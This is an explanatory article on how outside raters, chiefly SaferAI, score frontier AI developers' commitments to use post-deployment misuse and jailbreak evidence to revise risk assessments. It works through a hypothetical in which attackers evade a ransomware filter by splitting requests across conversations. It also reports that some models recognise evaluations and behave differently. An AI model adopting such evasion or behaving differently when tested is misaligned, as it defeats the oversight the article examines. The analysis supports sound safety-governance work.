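# How outside ratings judge whether AI developers feed post-deployment evidence back into risk decisions

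## What does it mean to feed post-deployment evidence back into risk decisions, and who rates it?

A safety framework is a frontier AI developer's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the best evidence about these risks appears only after release, when large numbers of people use a model, some try to misuse it, and a few find ways around its safeguards. Several outside assessors now score developers' safety practices, including whether a developer collects this post-deployment evidence and uses it to revise its decisions about risk.

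### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists three detailed policies published before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

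The AI Seoul Summit turned a practice of three companies into an industry norm. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, China's Zhipu.ai and the UAE's G42, had signed voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits signatories to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain what they will do if a model reaches one. In extreme cases, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

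In the same text, signatories also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including after release, to monitor whether their safeguards remain adequate, and to add safeguards where needed. They agreed to explain publicly any changes to their approach. The text does not specify who inside the company receives the evidence or how much of it should be enough to change a decision.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none at the time of its review. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks, so they matter beyond the companies that wrote them.

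### If a model can do this, then the developer must do that

Most frameworks require the developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. OpenAI, for example, classes a model as having "High" capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

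The most exact account of the rule comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, who borrowed its parts from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, ideally a probability of a given harm per year. Three further terms connect that tolerance to things a developer can measure:

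- A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a particular harm, ideally with a probability and a severity attached.
- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is. It is usually a capability, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes, with a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards.
- A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, with a minimum it must meet. The number of times per month that users get past the safeguards is one example.

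In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, must have a specified level of protection against theft. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of roughly $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Once a developer sets any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the third is determined.

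The risk model links a developer's risk tolerance, capability threshold and safeguard level, so evidence from use can change which thresholds and safeguards are adequate. If the developer learns that one step towards a harm is easier than it had assumed, the old safeguard no longer keeps the risk within tolerance at the same capability level, even if the AI model has not changed. The developer then has to strengthen the safeguard, lower the capability threshold or restrict the model. In practice the calculation is rarely this precise. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no developer had set an explicit tolerance of this kind, and that methods for tying capabilities to quantities of risk were still weak.

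The "then" half of the rule has also loosened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

### Why tests before release are not enough

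A developer tests its safeguards before release against the attacks its own staff and contractors can think of. Far more people look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or methods that get a model past its safeguards, once the model is released, and they can share what works. Stelling and colleagues point out that a new attack method can make a safeguard inadequate even if the model's capabilities haven't changed.

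A model's capabilities can also improve after deployment without further training. Developers and users find better prompts and add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, use other programs and retry after a failure. A model that was safely below a threshold in March may therefore cross it by September. Microsoft's framework commits the company to retest its models at least every six months, partly to catch such gains.

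Testers overlook some uses altogether. Campos and colleagues give the example of long inputs. An assessment of biological risk might concentrate on what a model learned during training and miss that a user could paste in a large body of specialist literature for the model to work from. Running the planned tests more carefully would not reveal this problem, because the fault is in the risk model.

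Tests also may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Some models can distinguish evaluations from real deployment and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries.

Learning from evidence after release cannot replace work before it. Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, but Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI may not allow this, because some of the possible harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be irreversible or global in scale. Blocked attempts, small incidents and a rising count of successful jailbreaks all come before a catastrophe, and they are informative if somebody examines them in time.

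### The feedback loop in five steps

General risk management standards already call for monitoring and review alongside every stage of the work, from planning to mitigation. These activities have had less attention in frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems at each stage but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the task manageable.

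The path from a problem in the world to a changed decision inside a developer has five steps.

1. Detect a problem in use. The signal may come from usage logs, abuse reports, outside researchers or news of an incident.
2. Analyse it. Staff establish what happened, how often it could happen again, and which assumption in the risk assessment it contradicts.
3. Bring it to whoever owns the risk assessment. In the scheme of Campos and colleagues this is the risk owner, a named person responsible for managing one particular risk.
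4. Revise the risk model, the threshold, the safeguard or the deployment. The owner may also decide that nothing needs to change, provided that the decision is a deliberate one with reasons.
5. Record and disclose the change. Inside the company the record belongs in a risk register, a running list of risks, their owners and the state of their safeguards. Outside it, the developer can revise the model's system card (the document that reports its tests, risks and safeguards), update its framework or file an incident report.

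Even Campos and colleagues are brief on step 4. They ask developers to update risk models and thresholds during training when red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, finds something significant. They also ask developers to continuously monitor KRIs and KCIs after release, and note that serious real-world incidents could prompt new safeguards. They do not explain how an incident should lead a developer to rewrite the risk model itself.

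In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model that is good at writing code, with a filter that blocks requests for ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. In testing, the filter stopped 95% of these requests. The developer used that result in its risk model and estimated a 0.2% chance per year of a major attack carried out with the model's help, well below its 1% tolerance.

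Three months later, in step 1, the abuse team notices a group of accounts asking for ransomware in harmless-looking pieces, each in a separate conversation, and assembling them elsewhere. In step 2, analysts repeat the method and find that the filter stops only 40 of every 100 attempts. The other 60 get through, twelve times the five assumed in the risk model. In step 3, the team takes this finding to the executive responsible for managing the risk of cyber misuse.

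If every attacker adopted the trick and nothing else in the risk model changed, the yearly estimate would rise from 0.2% to about 2.4%. In step 4, the executive enters the new figure, orders a filter that reads all of an account's conversations together, and restricts the strongest coding features to verified customers until the new filter passes its test. In step 5, the developer records the change in its risk register and publishes a revised system card, which explains the weakness without giving enough detail for others to copy the trick.

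If the abuse team had only banned the accounts, the immediate misuse would have ended. But the estimate of 0.2% would still stand, and the filter would still miss the trick when the next group discovered it. An outside rater can't easily tell from a published notice of banned accounts whether steps 3 and 4 followed, because the notice looks much the same either way.

### Promise, performance and quality

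A rating of the feedback loop can be based on the developer's promise to run it, evidence that it ran, or evidence that it ran well. In the ransomware case, the promise would be a commitment in the developer's framework to revise its safeguards in response to misuse. The evidence that the loop ran would be the revised system card, with its date and the reason for the change. How well the loop ran is harder to judge, because that depends on whether 40 in 100 was a fair measurement, whether the new filter works, and whether the executive should have withdrawn the coding features entirely.

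A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but, according to Stelling and colleagues, released Grok 4 without a model card. A developer could also have a good internal feedback process and publish almost nothing about it. Stelling and colleagues score frameworks at face value, and they accept that this may overrate a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through, or underrate one with good practices and sparse documentation. They add that public scoring may lead companies to make strong commitments for the sake of reputation.

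A developer can do what it promised and still manage risk poorly. It could set a capability threshold, test against it on schedule and report the results faithfully, but set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. To judge the quality of these practices, an assessor would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work as intended. Promises are far easier to rate because the text is public and readers can compare companies' wording.

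### The three assessors

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that specialises in risk management, rates developers using only their published safety frameworks. It gives each developer a percentage based on scores on 65 weighted criteria. Campos and Stelling both wrote their papers at SaferAI, so the organisation that proposed the scheme of KRIs and KCIs also grades companies against it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff gather public documents, benchmark results, news reports and companies' answers to a survey. A panel of seven outside experts then uses this material to assign each company letter grades in six domains and overall. Some domains concern what developers have done and others what they have published. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims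 and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who listed actions that developers could take to improve safety and compared them with public information about what each developer was doing. It gives percentages by category and overall, with more weight on the actions Stein-Perlman considers more important. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect anything developers have done since.

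The three assessors are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied for its domain on safety frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published research for its domain on existential safety. Its own panel grades both domains. When the assessors agree about a company, it may be partly because they looked at the same evidence.

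## How does SaferAI turn the feedback loop into a score?

Four of SaferAI's 65 criteria directly concern the feedback loop, and together they make up less than 4% of a developer's total score. Stelling and colleagues publish the checklists, weights and marks, so readers can trace how a sentence in a framework affects the score.

### From all public documents to frameworks only

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. For that edition, its researchers read everything a developer had made public, including system cards and research papers. The early rating system had grades out of 5, and "strong" risk management required a grade above 4. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's post about the system, reported that every company was still far from that level.

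In July 2025, SaferAI released an edition of its ratings with the 65 criteria and the percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI's researchers now read only the frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a system card or research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described a search for unforeseen risks in a 2022 research paper, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it. Second, developers publish very different amounts, so considering everything they publish could favour the larger ones. Third, system cards vary so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that raters struggle to score them consistently.

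These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments, but the change excluded most of the evidence that a feedback loop has run. In the ransomware example, the developer finally published a revised system card that explained the weakness. SaferAI's researchers could have counted that card in 2024, but now they give credit only if the developer's framework promised such revisions.

A developer's 2024 grade and its current percentage therefore measure different things. SaferAI intends to keep the newer method fixed so that it can track future progress, but the frameworks it rates keep changing. The paper's score for Anthropic is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July.

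### How a framework gets its marks

The paper covers the twelve companies that kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, the Korean internet company Naver, and G42. Their frameworks receive marks in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

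- Risk identification is about how the developer classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and models how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about the developer's risk tolerance and the KRI and KCI thresholds that follow from it.
- Risk treatment is about safeguards, and about continuing checks on both the model and the safeguards.
- Risk governance is about who decides, who can challenge or audit a decision, and what the company discloses.

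The criteria in each dimension form nested groups. For example, criterion 3.2.4.2 belongs to group 3.2.4 (monitoring for novel risks), which is part of group 3.2 (continuous monitoring) in dimension 3 (risk treatment).

SaferAI scores each criterion on a seven-step scale. A criterion that the framework never mentions gets 0%, and a bare acknowledgement gets 10%. Limited information gets 25%, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%. Substantial detail gets 75%, comprehensive detail gets 90%, and an exemplary treatment gets 100%. The steps are closer together at the ends because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a minimal one than to distinguish two middling efforts.

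The definitions of the upper steps refer to implementation, which at 90% "appears complete, robust, and mature". But frameworks consist largely of plans and promises, so the researchers can only judge how thorough a practice would be if the company followed its own description. Readers can easily miss this. Semafor, for example, said 100% meant that a company had implemented its mitigation measures in an exemplary fashion, which nobody could establish from frameworks alone.

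One researcher scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, 65 for each of the twelve companies, for sound reasoning and consistency. The team gives supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score, totaling more than 100,000 words. Because the reviewers started from the existing scores, the process doesn't measure how often two people scoring separately would agree. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might differ, especially over ambiguous passages.

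SaferAI scores firm promises above discretionary ones, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". It does this because one purpose of a framework is to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk materialises. Google DeepMind uses discretionary wording about learning after release. It writes that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe) and its mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Meta makes a firmer promise about its observations of deployed models: "We will update our Framework based on these observations."

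The choice of verb alone doesn't determine the score, though. The paper's appendix gives both companies 50% for describing how they check their safeguards, but its main text gives Google DeepMind 75%.

SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scores, G42's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes to the list of companies and to the results, where G42 comes third with 24%. In those footnotes, they don't specify what SaferAI contributed or whether anyone who worked on the framework also scored it. Even if the scoring was scrupulous, G42's framework probably matches the criteria more closely because SaferAI, which wrote the criteria, helped write it. Readers can check the quotations behind G42's marks. G42 received 25% on each of the two criteria about new risks found after release.

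### What the underlying scheme asks of monitoring

SaferAI derived its criteria from the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues. It calls the criteria an aspirational benchmark, based on what would be standard in industries such as nuclear power, and expects low scores because the field is young.

Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat capability tests throughout training and deployment. They want the schedule to depend partly on the computing power used in training and partly on the calendar, so that the tests also catch gains made after training. They also want independent outsiders to vet the test methods and be able to run their own tests.

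After deployment, a developer can also search its API logs, the records of requests that customers' software sends to a model, for real incidents. A KRI based on incidents is closer to actual harm than one based on test scores. Campos and colleagues suggest setting some thresholds for deployment, for example on cybersecurity incidents caused by language models, in case the earlier risk modelling was too optimistic. They also ask for external KRIs, which are signs of changing risk in the outside world, such as growing criminal use of language models.

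For governance, they recommend a clear escalation process for making rapid decisions when the level of risk changes. They also warn that managers have incentives to pass good news upwards, so senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk decision.

SaferAI awards marks for monitoring the outside world, but it has no separate criterion for two other parts of the original scheme, searching API logs and setting deployment thresholds. In the original scheme, red-teaming during training prompts developers to update their risk models. SaferAI has a criterion for this (1.3.2.2) and adds another for updating risk models after release (3.2.4.2). The two checklists are nearly the same, and the post-release one keeps an example about open-ended red-teaming.

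### Four criteria and five steps

These are the four criteria nearest the feedback loop, with what a framework must contain to do well on each:

- Finding new risks (3.2.4.1): a structured process for identifying new risk domains after release, or new risk models within known domains, and a reason to think the process will find them.
- Acting on new risks (3.2.4.2): a commitment that new risks or pathways to harm found by monitoring will trigger further risk modelling and scenario analysis. This may mean updating several risk models, or all of them.
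- Checking safeguards (3.2.2.1): systematic, continuous monitoring of whether safeguards still work, a justification that the developer would notice a failure, and a method for reducing the chance of missing one.
- Watching the outside world (2.2.1.3): measurable signs of risk beyond the model's test results, such as more successful cyberattacks using AI, a change in who uses the model, or better scaffolding. These signs must trigger suitable safeguards.

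The table matches these criteria with the five steps of the loop.

| Step | Criteria that bear on it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect a problem | Finding new risks; checking safeguards; watching the outside world | A dedicated search of usage logs for incidents |
| 2. Analyse it | Acting on new risks | How often a known problem will recur, and which assumption it contradicts |
| 3. Bring it to the risk owner | None | The whole step |
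| 4. Revise the assessment or the safeguards | Acting on new risks; watching the outside world | New estimates and thresholds for known risks |
| 5. Record and disclose the change | None | The whole step |

Some governance criteria come close to step 3. SaferAI gives marks for naming an owner for each risk, setting out what staff will do in an incident, and reporting regularly to senior management and the board. A developer could meet all of these criteria and still have no way for the abuse team's discovery to reach the person who owns the risk assessment.

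For step 5, SaferAI rewards developers that track risk levels over time and publish their KRI and KCI assessments. It gives no marks for recording which evidence led to which change, and none of the 65 checklists gives credit for keeping a change log. This gap is surprising because Stelling and colleagues criticise companies for revising their frameworks without change logs. They argue that without a log, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted legitimately or weakened its commitments.

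Criterion 2.2.4 also matters for step 4. A developer that can't show that its safeguards meet the required threshold must commit to pausing development or deployment until they do. It must also describe how it would withdraw a model already in use. Combined with continuous checks on safeguards, these requirements mean that a failing safeguard can lead to a deployment decision, although the developer could make that decision without ever correcting its risk model.

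In the ransomware case, the attackers used a new trick in a domain that the developer already covered. Discovering that the filter's success rate had fallen from 95% to 40% would count as checking safeguards. Correcting the yearly risk estimate from 0.2% to 2.4% would count as acting on new risks only if the scorers regarded the trick as a new pathway to harm. Developers probably discover entirely new risks less often than they learn that a known risk has become more likely, yet SaferAI's criteria barely cover revising estimates of known risks.

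### What the loop is worth

A criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weight of every group above it. The criterion for acting on new risks counts for 50% of monitoring for novel risks, which counts for 10% of continuous monitoring, which counts for 50% of risk treatment, which counts for 25% of the total.

| Criterion | Calculation | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
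| Finding new risks (3.2.4.1) | 25% × 50% × 10% × 50% | 0.625% |
| Acting on new risks (3.2.4.2) | 25% × 50% × 10% × 50% | 0.625% |
| Checking safeguards (3.2.2.1) | 25% × 50% × 40% × 40% | 2% |
| Watching the outside world (2.2.1.3) | 25% × 65% × 30% × 10% | 0.49% |
| All four | | 3.74% |

A developer that went from 0 to 100% on all four would gain 3.74 percentage points. Going from 0 to 25% on acting on new risks would add only 0.16 points, which would usually disappear when SaferAI rounds the total to a whole number.

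The total stays small even with a more generous count. Feeding red-teaming results into risk models is worth 0.6%, incident procedures 1.56%, and tracking risks and reporting them to management 0.83% each. Adding these brings the total to about 7.6%, and adding the commitment to pause, worth 3.25%, brings it to 10.8%.

Acting on new risks counts for well under half the average criterion weight of 1.54%. It counts for slightly less than a strong "tone from the top" (0.83%), meaning language in the framework that shows the company's commitment to managing risk, and a quarter as much as having an oversight body outside the board of directors. Searching for unknown risks before release, which SaferAI divides between internal and outside teams, counts for 5%, eight times as much as searching for them afterwards.

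SaferAI gives little weight to revising risk models, either before or after release. Updating a risk model after pre-release red-teaming is worth 0.6%, almost the same as updating it after release, so SaferAI doesn't always favour early work.

### Whether so low a weight is defensible

Stelling and colleagues write that they set each weight according to "our assessment of its importance for effective risk management". Their method section doesn't explain the weights further, so the case for SaferAI's judgement rests on the arguments in its two papers.

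Campos and colleagues argue that developers should do most risk management before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and teams face less commercial pressure to cut corners well before release. Some dangers, such as losing control of a model, could arise during training, before any post-deployment evidence exists, and some harms can't be reversed. A developer also needs a risk model, thresholds and safeguards before it has anything to revise, so it makes sense that these carry more weight than later revisions to them.

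This argument is weaker if the early estimates are poor, and Campos and colleagues consider the methods behind such estimates immature. A developer gains more from correcting its first estimate when that estimate is less reliable. On that reasoning, the loop deserves more weight now than it would in a mature industry such as aviation, where first estimates rest on decades of data.

Averaging is also a problem because a feedback loop needs every step to work, but a weighted average lets a good mark for one step make up for a zero on another. In the appendix, Cohere receives 50% for finding new risks and 0% for acting on them, which gives it 25% for the group. A company that finds new risks but never updates its risk models has completed only part of the loop. If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the developer's average would be 80%, but only about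 33% of problems would make it through all five steps (0.8⁵).

Different weights would help only a little. If SaferAI gave monitoring for novel risks the same weight as monitoring capabilities and monitoring safeguards, at 30% of continuous monitoring each, that group would rise from 1.25% to 3.75% of the total. Checking safeguards would fall from 2% to 1.5%, and the four criteria together would count for 5.7%. Any one process will have a small share of a total that covers everything from encryption to whistleblowing. The low weight is reasonable in a rating of risk management as a whole, but it makes the overall percentage almost useless as a guide to the feedback loop. The marks on the individual criteria are much more informative.

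## What do SaferAI's scores show about each developer?

SaferAI's total scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, and the median is 18%. The order is very different on the criteria most relevant to the feedback loop. For monitoring new risks after release, Anthropic gets 5% and Cohere gets 25%. Meta, fourth overall with 21%, has the highest score, 63%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the latest revision of SaferAI's paper, reports that a developer would score 54% if it matched, on each criterion, the best mark any developer achieved. Only Anthropic and OpenAI (33%) score above 25% overall, and no developer reaches 50% in any of the four dimensions.

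The table gives SaferAI's revised scores on the four criteria most closely related to feeding post-deployment evidence back into risk decisions. The third column is the average of the two scores for new risks.

| Developer | Total score | New risks after release (3.2.4) | Finding new risks (3.2.4.1) | Acting on new risks (3.2.4.2) | Checking safeguards (3.2.2.1) | Watching the outside world (2.2.1.3) |
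|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 63% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 5% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
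| xAI | 16% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

When the four criteria are combined using SaferAI's own weights, Meta gets 51% of the available marks and Google DeepMind 50%. OpenAI follows with 30%, Anthropic with 28%, and G42 and Cohere with 23% each. NVIDIA gets 16%, Naver 13%, Microsoft 10%, Amazon and xAI about 2% each, and Magic 0%.

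A developer that copied Meta's wording on new risks and Google DeepMind's on the other two criteria would score 68%, well above the 54% ceiling for whole frameworks. Companies have therefore already published fairly good promises about feeding post-deployment evidence back into risk decisions, but no single company has made all of them.

### The marks that SaferAI revised

In the earlier version, the main text and appendix disagreed on three scores. For checking safeguards, Google DeepMind got 75% in the main text and 50% in the appendix. For finding new risks, Meta got 50% in the main text and 75% in the appendix, and xAI got 10% and 25%. In the revision, the appendix agrees with the main text on all three. Google DeepMind's average for finding new risks also fell from 18% to 10%, which on SaferAI's scale is only possible if it now gets 10% on both criteria.

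The revision doesn't change the main findings. Meta still leads on new risks, although its average dropped from 75% to 63%, and Anthropic's stays at 5%. Nine developers now score 10% or less, compared with seven before. The two additions are Google DeepMind and xAI, which fell from 13% to 5%. The corrections barely change total scores, and the largest, 25 extra points for Google DeepMind on checking safeguards, adds only half a percentage point to its total.

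Some of Stelling and colleagues' company summaries contradict their scores. They call Meta the only developer that monitors risks outside its models, but give Google DeepMind 50% for this and Meta 25%. They also write that only Meta commits to scanning for new risks after release, but give Cohere the same 50% as Meta for finding them. A difference of one step on the scale therefore isn't strong evidence that one framework is better than another, but the gap between Meta and everyone else on acting on new risks is large enough to take seriously.

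### Meta's path from a new risk to a new test

Meta promises periodic exercises and workshops in which experts work out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. SaferAI gives Meta 50% for this, withholding a higher score because Meta says the "exact format may vary", doesn't say how often the exercises will happen, and doesn't explain why they would catch a new risk.

Meta scores 75% for acting on new risks, the highest of any developer on that criterion. It allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" to its assessment. If its experts identify a new catastrophic outcome, or a new way for a known one to happen, Meta commits to designing new tests for it. Such a clear path from discovering a risk to changing the assessment is rare in these frameworks.

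The weakness of Meta's process is the condition that triggers it. Stelling and colleagues point out that the process starts only if a model could make a whole attack possible. In the ransomware example, attackers got past the filter and the model wrote their malicious code, but they still had to break into a victim's network and spread the software. Meta could conclude that the model didn't enable the whole attack and leave its risk assessment unchanged.

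Meta also promises to observe models in use to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and to update its framework in response, but it doesn't make clear what would count as inadequate. It says safeguards should reduce risk to "moderate levels" but doesn't define the phrase. SaferAI gives Meta 10% for its safeguard thresholds.

The other developers have a similar problem, as none scores above 10% for stating in numbers how well its safeguards against misuse must work. SaferAI gives the example of a threshold requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. A developer with a threshold like that in its framework would have to respond if it measured a 3% success rate after release, whereas staff without one have to decide each time whether 3% is a problem, probably while the model is earning money.

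Meta gets 25% for watching the outside world because it acknowledges that "financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse" over time. The observation is sensible, but Meta doesn't name a cost it will track or a level at which it will act.

### How Google DeepMind shortened its promise

Google DeepMind gets almost as large a share of the marks as Meta, though for different promises. It scores only 10% on each criterion about new risks, but it has the highest marks of any developer for checking safeguards and for watching the outside world. Its mark for checking safeguards is based on a passage that Google DeepMind has weakened.

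Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework listed the evidence that the company's monitoring should draw on after release:

- incidents of misuse and attempted misuse
- results of further tests on models with their safeguards in place
- statistics about the company's intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes
- updated threat modelling, meaning revised accounts of who might misuse a model and how.

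This list covers most of the ransomware example. The suspicious accounts are examples of attempted misuse, repeating their method is a further test, and the corrected 2.4% estimate comes from updated threat modelling. Escalation statistics could even have shown whether such findings reached the people who needed them.

Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 in September 2025 in a post titled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The new version replaces the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". It also makes updates to safety cases optional. Under version 2.0, a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models", whereas under version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated" if the company decides that monitoring makes it necessary.

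Version 2.0 also named three bodies involved in these decisions: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's paper does not seem to reflect this change throughout, because its company summary still praises Google DeepMind for involving the three councils.

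Stelling and colleagues say that the shorter list and the optional updates both lowered Google DeepMind's mark for checking safeguards, but they don't give the earlier mark. If the mark fell to 75%, it must have been 90% or 100% before, so the two changes lowered Google DeepMind's total score by at most half a point.

It is hard to see why Google DeepMind's passage still deserves 75% when Meta's firmer promise to update its framework gets only 50%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind is the most explicit about monitoring safeguards, but doesn't commit to regular stress tests. Their earlier appendix gave the passage 50%. With that score, Google DeepMind would have 37% of the available marks on the four criteria instead of 50%.

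Google DeepMind's 50% for watching the outside world also looks generous. The company says it will consider "model independent information", including its own progress at accelerating AI research. That progress could well change how dangerous a model is, but the criterion is mainly about changes outside the company, such as a rise in successful cyberattacks using AI.

Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that a company can improve its internal process while publishing a simpler description of it, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company may also learn that its earlier commitments were badly designed. The three councils could still be meeting every month to review the same four kinds of evidence. Version 3.0 also covers harmful manipulation and sets capability levels for misaligned models, so it is still fairly substantial overall.

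This reply is right that nobody can infer weaker practice from the shorter text, but outsiders have lost a commitment they could hold Google DeepMind to. Under version 2.0, a journalist or regulator could ask how many misuse incidents the company had reviewed, or when it last updated its threat models. If Google DeepMind answered that it hadn't done so, it would be admitting that it had broken a published commitment. Under version 3.0, it could give the same answer and say that it hadn't considered an update necessary.

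The law may also encourage companies to promise less in their frameworks, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Google DeepMind published no explanation that would let outsiders tell whether it was avoiding liability, correcting a mistake or editing for length.

### Why the overall leader gets 5%

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic leads overall because it has the best marks in governance (49%) and risk treatment (41%). It is the only developer to get 100% for how often it tests its models, because it sets both a time interval and an increase in computing power after which it must test again.

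Those tests look for capabilities that Anthropic has already identified as dangerous. SaferAI found no process in the policy for discovering unfamiliar kinds of risk before or after release. It therefore gives Anthropic 0% for finding new risks and 10% for acting on them.

Version 2.2 did contain a relevant promise about known risks, for models deployed under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic had to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and define a process for reviewing the system's performance "on a reasonable cadence". SaferAI counted this promise towards checking safeguards, where Anthropic gets 50%.

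This promise is part of the same feedback loop. Suppose the developer in the ransomware example had written down before release that its filter must stop at least 90% of harmful requests. At the next review, staff would have found that it stopped only 40% of attempts that used the new trick, which would have clearly contradicted the assumption behind the release. Writing the standard down in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that 40% was acceptable.

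Such a review might still miss a harm that nobody expected, because staff can only compare a model's performance with standards that have already been written. Meta's workshops are meant to find that kind of harm. The phrase "reasonable cadence" is also vague, since it could mean every week or every year.

It is also unclear whether a bad result would change Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a deployed model's safeguards fell short, but it could have done this by blocking some accounts or adding a filter, without revising its estimate of the risk. The policy did, however, provide a way for important findings to reach the company's leaders. Anthropic's reports on capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, and the two then shared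 their decisions with the board.

Anthropic's score of 5% accurately reflects how little the company promised about unfamiliar risks, but it covers only part of the feedback loop. The combined score of 28% is a fairer measure of the whole loop, and it is still only about half of Meta's.

### OpenAI, xAI and Cohere

OpenAI's scores are nearly the same as Anthropic's, but OpenAI used to promise more. The early Beta version of its Preparedness Framework set up a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk as they appeared. OpenAI also wrote then that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues use this example to show that the industry's silence about unknown risks is recent.

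OpenAI's framework already has much of the internal structure that a feedback loop needs. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. OpenAI also describes more fully than any other developer what its safeguards against misuse should do, which is to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and limit some access to vetted users. The framework treats monitoring mainly as a way to stop misuse. Monitoring results could also show that the risk assessment is wrong, but OpenAI's score of 10% for acting on new risks means that SaferAI found almost nothing about using them that way.

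xAI gets 10% for finding new risks because it mentions watching how people use its deployed models. SaferAI reads the scope as limited to risks already in the framework, since xAI refers to "risks such as the kind contemplated herein". It gives xAI nothing for acting on new risks or checking safeguards.

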